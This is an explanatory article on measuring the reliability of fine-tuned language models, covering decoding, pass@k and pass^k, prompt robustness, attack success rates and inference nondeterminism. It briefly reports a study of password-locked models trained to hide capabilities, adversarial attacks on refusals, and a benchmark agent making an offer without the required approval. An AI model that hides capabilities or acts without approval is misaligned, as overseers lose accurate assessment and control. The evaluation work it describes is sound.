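# Robustness of fine-tuned language model behaviour to sampling variation and adversarial prompts

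## What does it mean to say that a fine-tuned model has a capability?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, then fine-tune it by training it further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or on rewards for its own answers (reinforcement learning). Some fine-tuned models are general chat models, while others serve a single task such as writing code. People describe both kinds by what they can do, such as solving school algebra or refusing requests for help with weapons. But a fine-tuned model may answer a request correctly once and wrongly a minute later, and it may fail more often when someone rewords the request or writes it to cause a failure. Robustness is the degree to which a behaviour persists across repeated attempts and these changes to the request.

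If a model solves the same problem in six out of ten attempts, something other than the model or the problem, such as random sampling, must explain why some attempts succeed and others fail. Saying that the model "can solve the problem" is true if "can" means that success is possible, but misleading if it means that a user can rely on the next attempt.

The strongest systems of late 2026 raise the same difficulty. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose models a simulated working day in an office and ran every task three times. The best model, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, passed 84.0% of the tasks at least once (pass@3) but only 50.0% on all three runs (pass^3). The choice of sense can even reverse a ranking. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents with five runs per task, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on more tasks than GPT-6 Astra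 (47 against 36), but on all five runs for fewer tasks (9 against 15).

A score averaged over many problems doesn't show how reliably a model solves each one. A model that scores 60% on ten problems may solve six every time and the other four never, or it may solve each one on six attempts out of ten. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) works through a similar ten-task example and distinguishes tasks a model can no longer do from tasks it still does on some attempts.

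### From probabilities to text

A language model does not compute an answer directly. At each position in a text it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

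P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into one text among the many possible ones. It selects a token, appends it, runs the model again on the longer text and repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting named temperature. If uᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the adjusted probability is

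pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, with scores 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the first has probability 0.73. This rises to 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.62 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Another common setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens altogether. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities. With four tokens at 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and p set to 0.9, the last token is discarded and the other three rise to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16.

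These settings alone can produce the model that succeeds six times in ten. Suppose a solution has five points at which a wrong token makes it fail, and the right token has probability 0.9 at each when the temperature is 1. The solution is then correct with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If each point is a choice between two tokens, the same model with the same prompt succeeds with probability 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.24 at a temperature of 2.

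Greedy decoding would solve this problem every time, but only because the right token is the most likely one at all five points. If a wrong token were the most likely at even one point, greedy decoding would always fail, while sampling would still occasionally succeed. Getting the same result every time is therefore little evidence that the result is good.

Leaving some randomness in also has practical benefits. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2, a model from 2019, repeated itself endlessly when the decoding procedure searched for the most probable text, and became incoherent when it sampled from the full unadjusted distribution. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can also get stuck in loops at low temperature, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gives 0.6 to 1 as the range providers usually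 recommend. Testers mostly follow such advice. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, ran GPT-5 at temperature 1.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.6, as their providers recommended. A published score therefore describes a model with particular decoding settings, and under the usual settings the model's answers normally vary somewhat between attempts.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning alters the probabilities themselves. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. As Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, set it out, supervised fine-tuning minimises

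−Σ π\*(y | x) log π(y | x)

where π\* is the source of the example answers. The sum shrinks as the model puts more probability on the answers in the examples. Reinforcement learning has no example answers to copy. The model produces its own, a reward r scores them (1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, in the simplest case), and training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the base model (the model before this round of fine-tuning), and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The second term penalises drift from the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

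For a single prompt, the best solution to this second problem multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. A model that solves a training problem six times in ten has odds of 1.5 to 1 of answering correctly. With β at 0.5, the optimum multiplies those odds by about 7.4, which raises the success rate to 0.92. Fine-tuning of this kind can therefore make a model much more reliable on a problem without making it certain to succeed.

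Both formulas contain terms only for the prompts in the training set, so the model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how the changed weights carry over. To measure some of these side effects, Chen and colleagues took chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama and Qwen families, fine-tuned each on one task (following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic), and tested it on the others, along with mathematics and safety questions. Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the untrained tasks, often severely, while reinforcement learning achieved similar gains on the target task without a noticeable drop elsewhere. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports a pattern that may explain the difference. The further fine-tuning moved the model's distribution from the base model's on the new task, the more the model lost on old ones, whichever method was used. Chen and colleagues tested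 small models, and the size of the losses may differ in larger ones, but there is still no guarantee against such losses, because the objectives cover only the training prompts.

### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

If outputs vary with the prompt and the decoding, a model may fail a test because of how it was tested, even if it has the capability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, a study of models deliberately trained to hide what they can do, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) informally distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example, the task is to translate single words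 from French into English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

Under these definitions, one successful prompt shows that a model has a capability, but no number of failed prompts can rule it out, because a better prompt might exist. Cognitive scientists draw a similar distinction between competence and performance, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) notes that either can occur without the other, as when a student does well by cheating or a knowledgeable student panics and does badly.

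The definition depends on the word "reasonable", and the dictionary example settles only the extreme case. A prompt might instead contain ten translated words as a demonstration, or a rule for recognising common endings. With enough help of this kind, the prompt supplies the answer itself, but the definition doesn't specify how much is too much. This is harder to judge when prompts are found by automated search. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes prompts tuned by the same gradient methods that train the model. Such a prompt contains no readable dictionary, but it has been fitted to the task, and nobody can tell by reading it how much of the skill it supplies.

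Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest a test for whether a model's output counts as an attempt at a task. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but that answer is not evidence that it can add. The test changes 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and replaces the plus sign with the word "plus", which should not. Harding and Sharadin count the output as an attempt at addition only if it responds correctly to both changes. On their account, a model has the capability if its attempts reliably succeed under some set of conditions.

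Their procedure is awkward for studying robustness because it discards outputs that fail the test. It may therefore exclude an answer that flips when someone rewords the question, instead of counting it against the model. They do warn that the evidence weakens as the procedure discards more outputs, and that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any rewording changes the task.

A second gap in the definition is that it sets no minimum for how often the model must succeed under a reasonable prompt. Harding and Sharadin show why some minimum is necessary with an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a non-zero chance of producing any correct answer, but nobody would credit it with the corresponding capabilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum by counting a task as feasible only when the probability of success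 clears a threshold that rules out lucky guesses. The model that succeeds six times in ten has the capability at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The choice of threshold depends on how serious a failure would be and whether anyone can check the answers, not on any fact about the model.

A capability claim should also state the range of inputs it covers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes claims of the form "the model has this capability over this domain", and distinguishes a capability that is absent from one that is partially or robustly present. A usable claim would therefore name the task and its inputs, the kind of prompt, the decoding settings and the success rate. For example, a second tester could check the claim that a model "solves problems of this type six times in ten, at temperature 1, when asked plainly".

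### Capabilities and dispositions

Refusing harmful requests is a trained disposition, or tendency to respond in a certain way, also called a propensity, rather than a capability like solving problems. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) express this difference mathematically in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. For a capability, they model the chance of success as σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, θ is the model's level, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets the steepness, so more capability always helps. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so success is likely only inside a band. Refusal fits this pattern because a model with too little of it assists with harm, and a model with too much turns away harmless questions.

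Evidence from *CoworkerBench* suggests that a model can have one kind of property without the other. In one task the agent plays a television programming director and must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager approves. Astra 6.2 passed on one run of three and made the unapproved offer on the other two. The email was easy to write, and the model failed by sending it without approval. Across the benchmark, models' standing on a broad index of general capability correlated strongly with most of their results (0.87) but only weakly with whether they kept confidences (0.30).

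A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, and a user who can check answers may simply try again. But when a model trained to refuse gives harmful help, that response shows the capability was there all along. Harding and Sharadin argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chat models to refuse, mostly changes how often a model attempts a harmful task, not how often it succeeds when it tries. Someone seeking harmful help can also retry. If a model refuses their request nine times in ten and the attempts are independent, asking ten times gives them a 65% chance of at least one answer.

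Whether a model refuses a harmful request can vary with temperature and random seed. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, running each request under 20 combinations of the two settings. Depending on the model, responses to 18% to 28% of the requests changed between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Responses to requests for copyrighted text varied far more than those to any other group, so the figures are weaker evidence about plainly harmful requests. Official practice now also treats a model's tendencies separately from its capabilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) called for separate tests of dangerous capabilities and of the propensity to use them harmfully, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes an EU code of practice under which providers examine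 both.

### Three sources of variation

Whether the property in question is a capability or a disposition, three things can make its expression, the showing of it in actual outputs, unreliable: repeated sampling, ordinary rewording, and adversarial choice of input. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the assumptions behind AI testing, provide a formula that helps to keep them apart. They write the observed result on question i as

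φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the underlying ability on that question, s is the effect of its phrasing, r the effect of settings such as temperature, g the effect of surrounding context, and ε is random noise.

When everything else is fixed, variation between repeated samples shows up in ε and averages out over more attempts. Rewording changes s, and a tester can't detect that effect by repeating a single phrasing, however many times. Jo and Wilson can recover the underlying ability only by assuming that s averages to zero over the natural ways of asking a question, so a tester has to sample phrasings as well as answers. An adversary searches for the phrasing on which s is lowest, and a model with an excellent average over ordinary requests can still fail every time on that phrasing.

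## How is unreliable behaviour measured?

Measuring any of these three kinds of variation takes more than one attempt at a task. Measurement starts from p, the probability that one attempt at a given task succeeds under a fixed prompt and fixed decoding settings. A tester estimates p by running the task n times and dividing the number of successes, c, by n. Most measures of unreliability combine the values of p from many tasks.

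### One success in k attempts, or k successes in k

If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains, and the chance that every attempt succeeds is p multiplied by itself k times:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A benchmark score is the average of either pass@k or pass^k over all tasks. At k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, except on tasks where the chance of success on a single attempt is exactly 0 or 1.

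pass@k is the more useful figure when someone can check every answer and keep a correct one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it for Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on public code, because unit tests can check a program automatically. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each, and 70.2% when it had 100 samples per problem. The higher figure assumes that the tests pick out the correct program. A further fine-tuned version, Codex-S, solved 77.5% of the problems on that assumption, but only 44.5% when Chen and colleagues had to choose one of the 100 programs without running the tests, by taking the one with the highest average log-probability per token.

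Pass@k favours varied output because it counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is correct. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so the two scores for the same model may come from different decoding settings.

pass^k is more useful when every attempt has consequences, as in customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for that purpose. In their benchmark, a general chat model acts as a shop's or an airline's agent, talks to a customer simulated by another model, and looks up or changes records in a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the replies contain the required information. The simulated customer's messages vary between attempts too, so pass^k here reflects some variation in wording as well as the agent's own sampling.

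GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. The second figure, pass^8, would have been about 2% (0.61⁸) if the model had had a 61% chance of solving each task, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks and failed the rest. The tasks must therefore have differed widely in how reliably GPT-4o solved them.

A high pass^k is evidence of reliable behaviour only if the grader is accurate. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, whatever the value of k. Those tasks called for leaving the database unchanged (for example, by denying a refund), and the grader required nothing more.

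### Estimating both from n attempts

Estimates of pass@k and pass^k are wrong on average if the observed success rate c/n is simply substituted for p in the formulas. Suppose p is 0.5 and the tester makes two attempts. The true pass^2 is 0.25, but c/n is 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so its square averages 0.375. The same substitution gives an average pass@2 of 0.625, below the true value of 0.75.

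Counting selections of attempts avoids this bias. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from the n on record, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. The estimates for one task are therefore

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

These estimates are unbiased because any k of the n attempts are k independent attempts. The chance that a selection contains only failures is (1 − p)ᵏ, and averaging over all selections doesn't change that expected value. With ten attempts, six successes and k = 3, there are 120 selections, of which 4 contain only failures and 20 only successes. The estimates are therefore 0.97 for pass@3 and 0.17 for pass^3, whereas substituting 0.6 for p in the formulas would give 0.94 and 0.22. If fewer than k attempts fail, every selection includes a success,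 so the estimate of pass@k is 1.

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. If the number of samples per task, n, equals k, each task contributes only a 0 or a 1, which is why Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the pass@k estimator requires independent draws from the model and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. It also warns against using the number of test cases for a single program as n, because those test cases all check one attempt and give no information about what another attempt would produce.

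For agents that use tools, the length of each attempt also matters, so *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) varies both k and the number of rounds of tool use allowed per attempt.

### Two models with the same average

A direct measure of consistency comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Their outcome consistency score is the average over tasks of

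(2p − 1)²

with the observed success rate standing in for p. It equals 1 for a task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for a task on which it succeeds half the time. The score is closely related to agreement between attempts. Two attempts at one task have the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)², and doubling that and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)².

The earlier example of two models that both score 60% shows how the measures differ. Model A has a 0.6 probability of solving each task on any attempt, while model B always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest.

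| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| pass^5 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Model A is better for someone who can check answers and retry, while Model B is better for unattended work, as long as its user can find out which tasks it fails and avoid giving it those tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also regard a fixed set of failures as far more manageable than unpredictable ones. But users can't choose between the models on the consistency score alone, because a model that failed every task every time would also score 1.

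With few runs, the score overstates the consistency of an inconsistent model. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. With five runs, model A would score 0.23 on average instead of 0.04, because chance alone moves the observed success rate away from 0.5 on many tasks. The expected excess is 4p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as the number of runs, n, grows. A tester can remove it by rewriting the score as 1 − 4p(1 − p) and multiplying the observed p(1 − p) by n/(n − 1).

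The decoding settings also affect what the score measures. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model that supported it, so those models' scores reflect only the variation that remains without deliberate sampling, such as rounding differences when a server processes many requests at once. They acknowledge that this may overestimate the reliability of an agent that needs a higher temperature to perform best.

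Two successful attempts can still differ in ways that matter for auditing or budgeting. To measure such differences, Rabanser and colleagues compare how often the agent takes each type of action across runs, and count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's. For resource use, they divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean and average this ratio over resources such as time and money. The score is exp(−x), where x is that average, so 1 means identical resource use in every run.

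### Best and worst runs

Some tasks have graded scores instead of a pass or a fail. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured variation in such scores with percentiles. They took complete instructions, such as a school arithmetic problem, and revealed them piece by piece over several turns to 15 general chat models. They simulated ten conversations per instruction at temperature 1 and scored each from 0 to 100. For each instruction they then computed

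aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

and averaged the results over instructions. Compared with giving the whole instruction at once, the piecemeal version lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Most of the fall in the average score therefore came from a wider gap between good and bad runs, with a smaller loss at the top.

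Aptitude and unreliability can each change without the other. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measured both in question answering over several turns. When the models answered from memory, aptitude fell and unreliability stayed the same. When they could retrieve documents, aptitude held steady and unreliability rose sharply. An average score would have fallen in both cases, so it would not have distinguished them.

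Percentiles work less well on pass-or-fail tasks, which made up four of the six task types in Laban and colleagues' experiment. Suppose ten runs each score 0 or 100, and the tester interpolates linearly between neighbouring scores, as *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* does. Any number of successes from two to eight then gives an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so the average has to accompany the percentiles to tell these cases apart. By these measures, model A would have an aptitude of nearly 100 and an unreliability of about 96, while model B would have an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0.

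"Aptitude" here is also narrower than capability as defined earlier, because it describes the best tenth of runs under one presentation of the task. A different presentation might raise it.

### Measures for changes of prompt

To measure prompt robustness, a tester writes several versions of a request that mean the same thing and records the accuracy under each. Suppose the original wording of a test gives 0.75 and four paraphrases give 0.80, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.52. Four summaries are possible:

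- The spread across prompts, here the range from best to worst, is 0.28. A standard deviation would also serve.
- The worst-prompt accuracy is 0.52.
- The share of prompts that reach a threshold of 0.75 is three in five.
- The average accuracy on the paraphrases, 0.70, divided by the baseline accuracy of 0.75 is 0.93.

Rabanser and colleagues use the last of these, with five paraphrases per task and a cap at 1. The ratio of 0.93 barely shows that the model scored 23 points lower on one wording. The ratio also depends on which wording is the baseline. If the baseline were the wording that gives 0.52, the other four would average 0.76, so the ratio would exceed 1 and the cap would give the same model a perfect score.

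Worst-prompt accuracy can only fall, and the range can only widen, as the tester tries more prompts, so neither is comparable between studies that used different numbers of prompts. Results also depend on the kind of change made to the prompt. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop from the clean wording separately for each kind of change. For Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks, that drop averaged 6.5 points for typos and other word-level changes but 0.4 points for paraphrases.

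All four summaries compare whole-test accuracies, which can hide changes on individual questions. Suppose a model gets eight of ten questions right under each of two wordings, but misses a different pair each time. The spread is zero and the ratio is 1, yet the model gets only six questions right under both wordings. Detecting this requires keeping the results for each question and counting those the model gets right under every wording, which is pass^k with wordings in place of repeated samples.

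### Attack success rate

Rabanser and colleagues limit their measures to natural variation and accidental faults. For deliberate attacks, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an adversarial prompt produces the unwanted behaviour within a stated number of tries. A test case is typically one harmful request that the model should refuse.

If each try at a request succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. This is pass@k, with a successful attack counted as a pass. If q is 0.05 for every request, the attack success rate is 5% after one try, 40% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so a paper that reports 5% and another that reports 99% could describe the same attack on the same model. But if the attack always works on one request in twenty and never on the rest, the rate stays at 5% regardless of the number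 of tries. Given a single rate without the number of tries, a reader can't tell whether anyone could break the model by persisting or whether it has a few fixed weaknesses.

The unbiased pass@k estimator applies only when the tries are independent draws. If an attacker rewrites the prompt after each failure, the tries depend on one another, so the tester should treat the whole attack, with its full budget of tries, as one attempt and repeat the attack.

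The attack success rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success. Suppose that, of 100 responses to harmful requests, 30 contain no refusal but only 10 contain instructions that would work. The rate is 30% if the judge counts every response without a refusal, but 10% if it requires usable help. The judge's errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, a model that never gives harmful help will still appear to fail on about 63% of requests after 100 tries each.

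### Separating the sources of variance

When a score varies, a tester usually wants to know how much of the variation comes from each source. For a right-or-wrong answer with an overall success rate of 0.6, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, for both model A and model B. The law of total variance divides it into two parts:

total variance = variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) within tasks

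*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variance between tasks data variance and the variance within tasks prediction variance. Model A's variance of 0.24 is all within tasks, because its tasks are equally hard and its results differ only through random sampling, while Model B's is all between tasks.

To estimate the two parts, the tester draws K samples for each task. The tester estimates the within-task variance by averaging the observed p(1 − p) across tasks and multiplying by K/(K − 1). Chance adds to the variance of the observed success rates across tasks, so the tester subtracts the within-task variance divided by K to estimate the between-task variance. Without this correction, the between-task estimate for model A with five samples per task would be about 0.05, when the true value is zero.

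Lowering the temperature may only move variance from within questions to between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below becomes 0. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar shift when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Sampling accounted for most of the variance at a temperature of 0.8, and differences between questions accounted for most of it at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

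Measuring the effect of prompts separately requires a third level of sampling. Suppose a model solves a task with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.3 under another, and the tester uses each equally often. The overall success rate is again 0.6 and the total variance is 0.24, of which 0.09 comes from the difference between wordings and 0.15 from sampling within each wording. A tester who ran each wording only once couldn't separate the two and might attribute all 0.24 to the prompt. Brittlebench's brittleness score is the share of total variance that arises within a question when the wording changes, and it reached about half for some models. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they describe the prompt component as an upper bound.

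*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a fuller breakdown, distinguishing a prompt that is worse for all questions from one that helps on some and hurts on others. The earlier example, in which two wordings each produced eight correct answers, is purely of the second kind. Messing also requires the prompt variants to keep the same task, content, answer format and scoring, since otherwise the tester would be comparing different tests.

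Fine-tuning adds another source of variation, the training seed, a random number that sets such things as the order of the training examples. Models trained with the same data and settings but different seeds can behave differently. Wang shows that this variation needs separate treatment because it doesn't average out the way sampling luck does. Sampling luck is independent from question to question, so it tends to cancel out over a long test. A different seed changes the weights the model uses for every question, which can raise or lower the scores of many answers together. If retraining typically shifts the average score by 3 points, increasing the test from 100 questions to 10,000 will not remove that shift.

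The only way to measure how much behaviour varies with the training seed is to fine-tune several models with different seeds and test each of them. This is necessary for a claim about a training method, but not for a claim about one released model. The size of the effect isn't predictable. Among pairs of models that differed only in their seed, Wang found statistically significant differences more often than expected by chance on the Natural Questions benchmark and less often on HellaSwag.

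### Why repeated samples are not extra tasks

Repeated answers to the same task can be correlated, and treating them as independent can then make a confidence interval too narrow. Suppose a tester gives models A and B 100 tasks each and draws ten answers per task. If the variance of a single answer's score is 0.24, treating each model's 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of √(0.24/1000), or 0.015, and a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.03.

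This is correct for model A. For model B, the ten answers to each task are all right or all wrong, so nine of them add no information. The tester has only 100 independent results, so the standard error is √(0.24/100), or 0.049, and the interval is about ±0.10, more than three times as wide as for model A. Real models fall between the two.

The remedy that Miller recommends is to average the answers to each task first and then compute the standard error from the task averages. This gives the right result for both models. In general, with N tasks and K answers to each,

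variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks / K) / N

so extra samples reduce only the second term. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, going from one answer per question to four halves the variance, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it. Beyond that, only more tasks help.

The interval describes uncertainty about a wider population of similar tasks. If the tester cares only about these 100 tasks, model B's score is exact. Wang accepts this narrower aim in some cases, such as when a test's questions are fixed and published.

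The same problem arises whenever results come in related groups, for instance when several questions concern one passage of text. Miller's clustered standard error handles this by adding a term for each pair of results in the same group:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of results, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different results i and j within a group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. Chandrahas (2026) takes an equivalent approach in *evalci*, a software library for such calculations, by resampling whole groups of results instead of single answers. Neither method is reliable with very few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard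 errors are then too small, and that some benchmarks draw their problems from only two to ten sources.

### Varying repetition and wording together

Users of a deployed model meet several kinds of variation at once, so *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) defines a reliability surface, R(k, ε, λ), as the average pass^k over tasks when the tester changes the tasks' wording at intensity ε and makes the agent's tools fail at intensity λ. At ε = 0.1, the changes are synonyms, different date formats and reordered constraints. At ε = 0.2, the tester adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and mid-task corrections. The tool faults include timeouts, rate limits and incomplete responses. A program checks whether the task ended in the right state, such as a confirmed booking for the right passenger, so the agent may take a different route to the same result.

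Gupta tested two general chat models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two agent designs on 20 tasks about scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model was tested at three levels of ε and two of λ, with two runs per combination, for a total of 480 runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.88% with the original wording to 88.12% at ε = 0.2.

*ReliabilityBench* labels its 96.88% figure both pass@1 and pass^2, but that figure and the second one fit only single runs. They equal 155 and 141 successes out of 160 runs, whereas 96.88% of the 80 pairs of runs would be 77.5 pairs. Because the experiment has only 20 tasks and k never exceeds 2, it demonstrates the design better than it measures the reliability surface. Each value of ε is a label for a set of changes, so 0.2 does not mean twice as much difficulty as 0.1.

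The value of pass^k depends on whether the tester changes a task's wording once before all the attempts or before each one. In Gupta's definition, the tester perturbs the task and then computes pass^k for that one version. For the earlier task, which a model solves with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.3 under another, the average pass^2 is (0.9² + 0.3²)/2, or 0.45, if both attempts use the same wording. If the tester instead picks a wording at random for each attempt, as when two customers phrase the same request in their own way, pass^2 is 0.6², or 0.36.

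## How much does a fine-tuned model's behaviour change from one sample to the next?

Two attempts at a task can end very differently even when the prompt, the model and the decoding settings stay fixed. The model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a different choice early on changes the probabilities of everything that follows. Suppose a model starts solving a geometry problem with "Let x be the width" on one attempt and "Let x be the perimeter" on the next. The two solutions need different equations, and one set may be much easier to get wrong.

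Small error rates also compound over a long answer. If a model completes each step of a 20-step task correctly with probability 0.98, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, it completes the whole task correctly with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%. Over 100 steps, the probability falls to 13%. This assumes that the model never recovers from an error. If it catches and corrects half of its errors, its success rate rises to 99% per step and 82% over 20 steps.

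In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that longer solutions to mathematics problems were more often wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. Errors that compound over a long solution would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency for models to write more on harder problems.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured when repeated runs of tool-calling agents diverge. Six general chat models attempted each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, ten times at temperature 1. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. But most tasks needed only two or three tool calls, so many runs had little chance to diverge later.

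Runs of the same task usually called the same tools in the same order (average similarity 0.87 out of 1), but often with different arguments, such as search terms (0.69). When the order of tools was consistent, 90.2% of runs succeeded, compared with 61.2% when it was not. Variation in the arguments had no detectable relation to success. The link between tool order and success may not be causal, because a confusing task could cause both an inconsistent order and a high failure rate.

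### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, although in theory it should give the same one every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen3 chat model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

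The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result each time. For this reason, Thinking Machines Lab rejects, for ordinary text generation, the common explanation that the order varies because the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish unpredictably.

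A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on traffic. To keep the hardware busy, the server's software divides long sums differently for small and large batches, which causes tiny differences in token scores. The answer to one user's request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, although not on what they asked. These differences change the output of greedy decoding only when the two most probable tokens have nearly equal scores, but such near-ties are common over a long answer, and each one can change the text that follows.

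When Thinking Machines Lab used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds with this software, up from 26 without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang also lets a user fix the random seed of each request, which makes sampling repeatable at higher temperatures too. Repeatable output helps with debugging, but the near-ties between tokens remain, so a trivial change to the prompt could still change which token the model picks.

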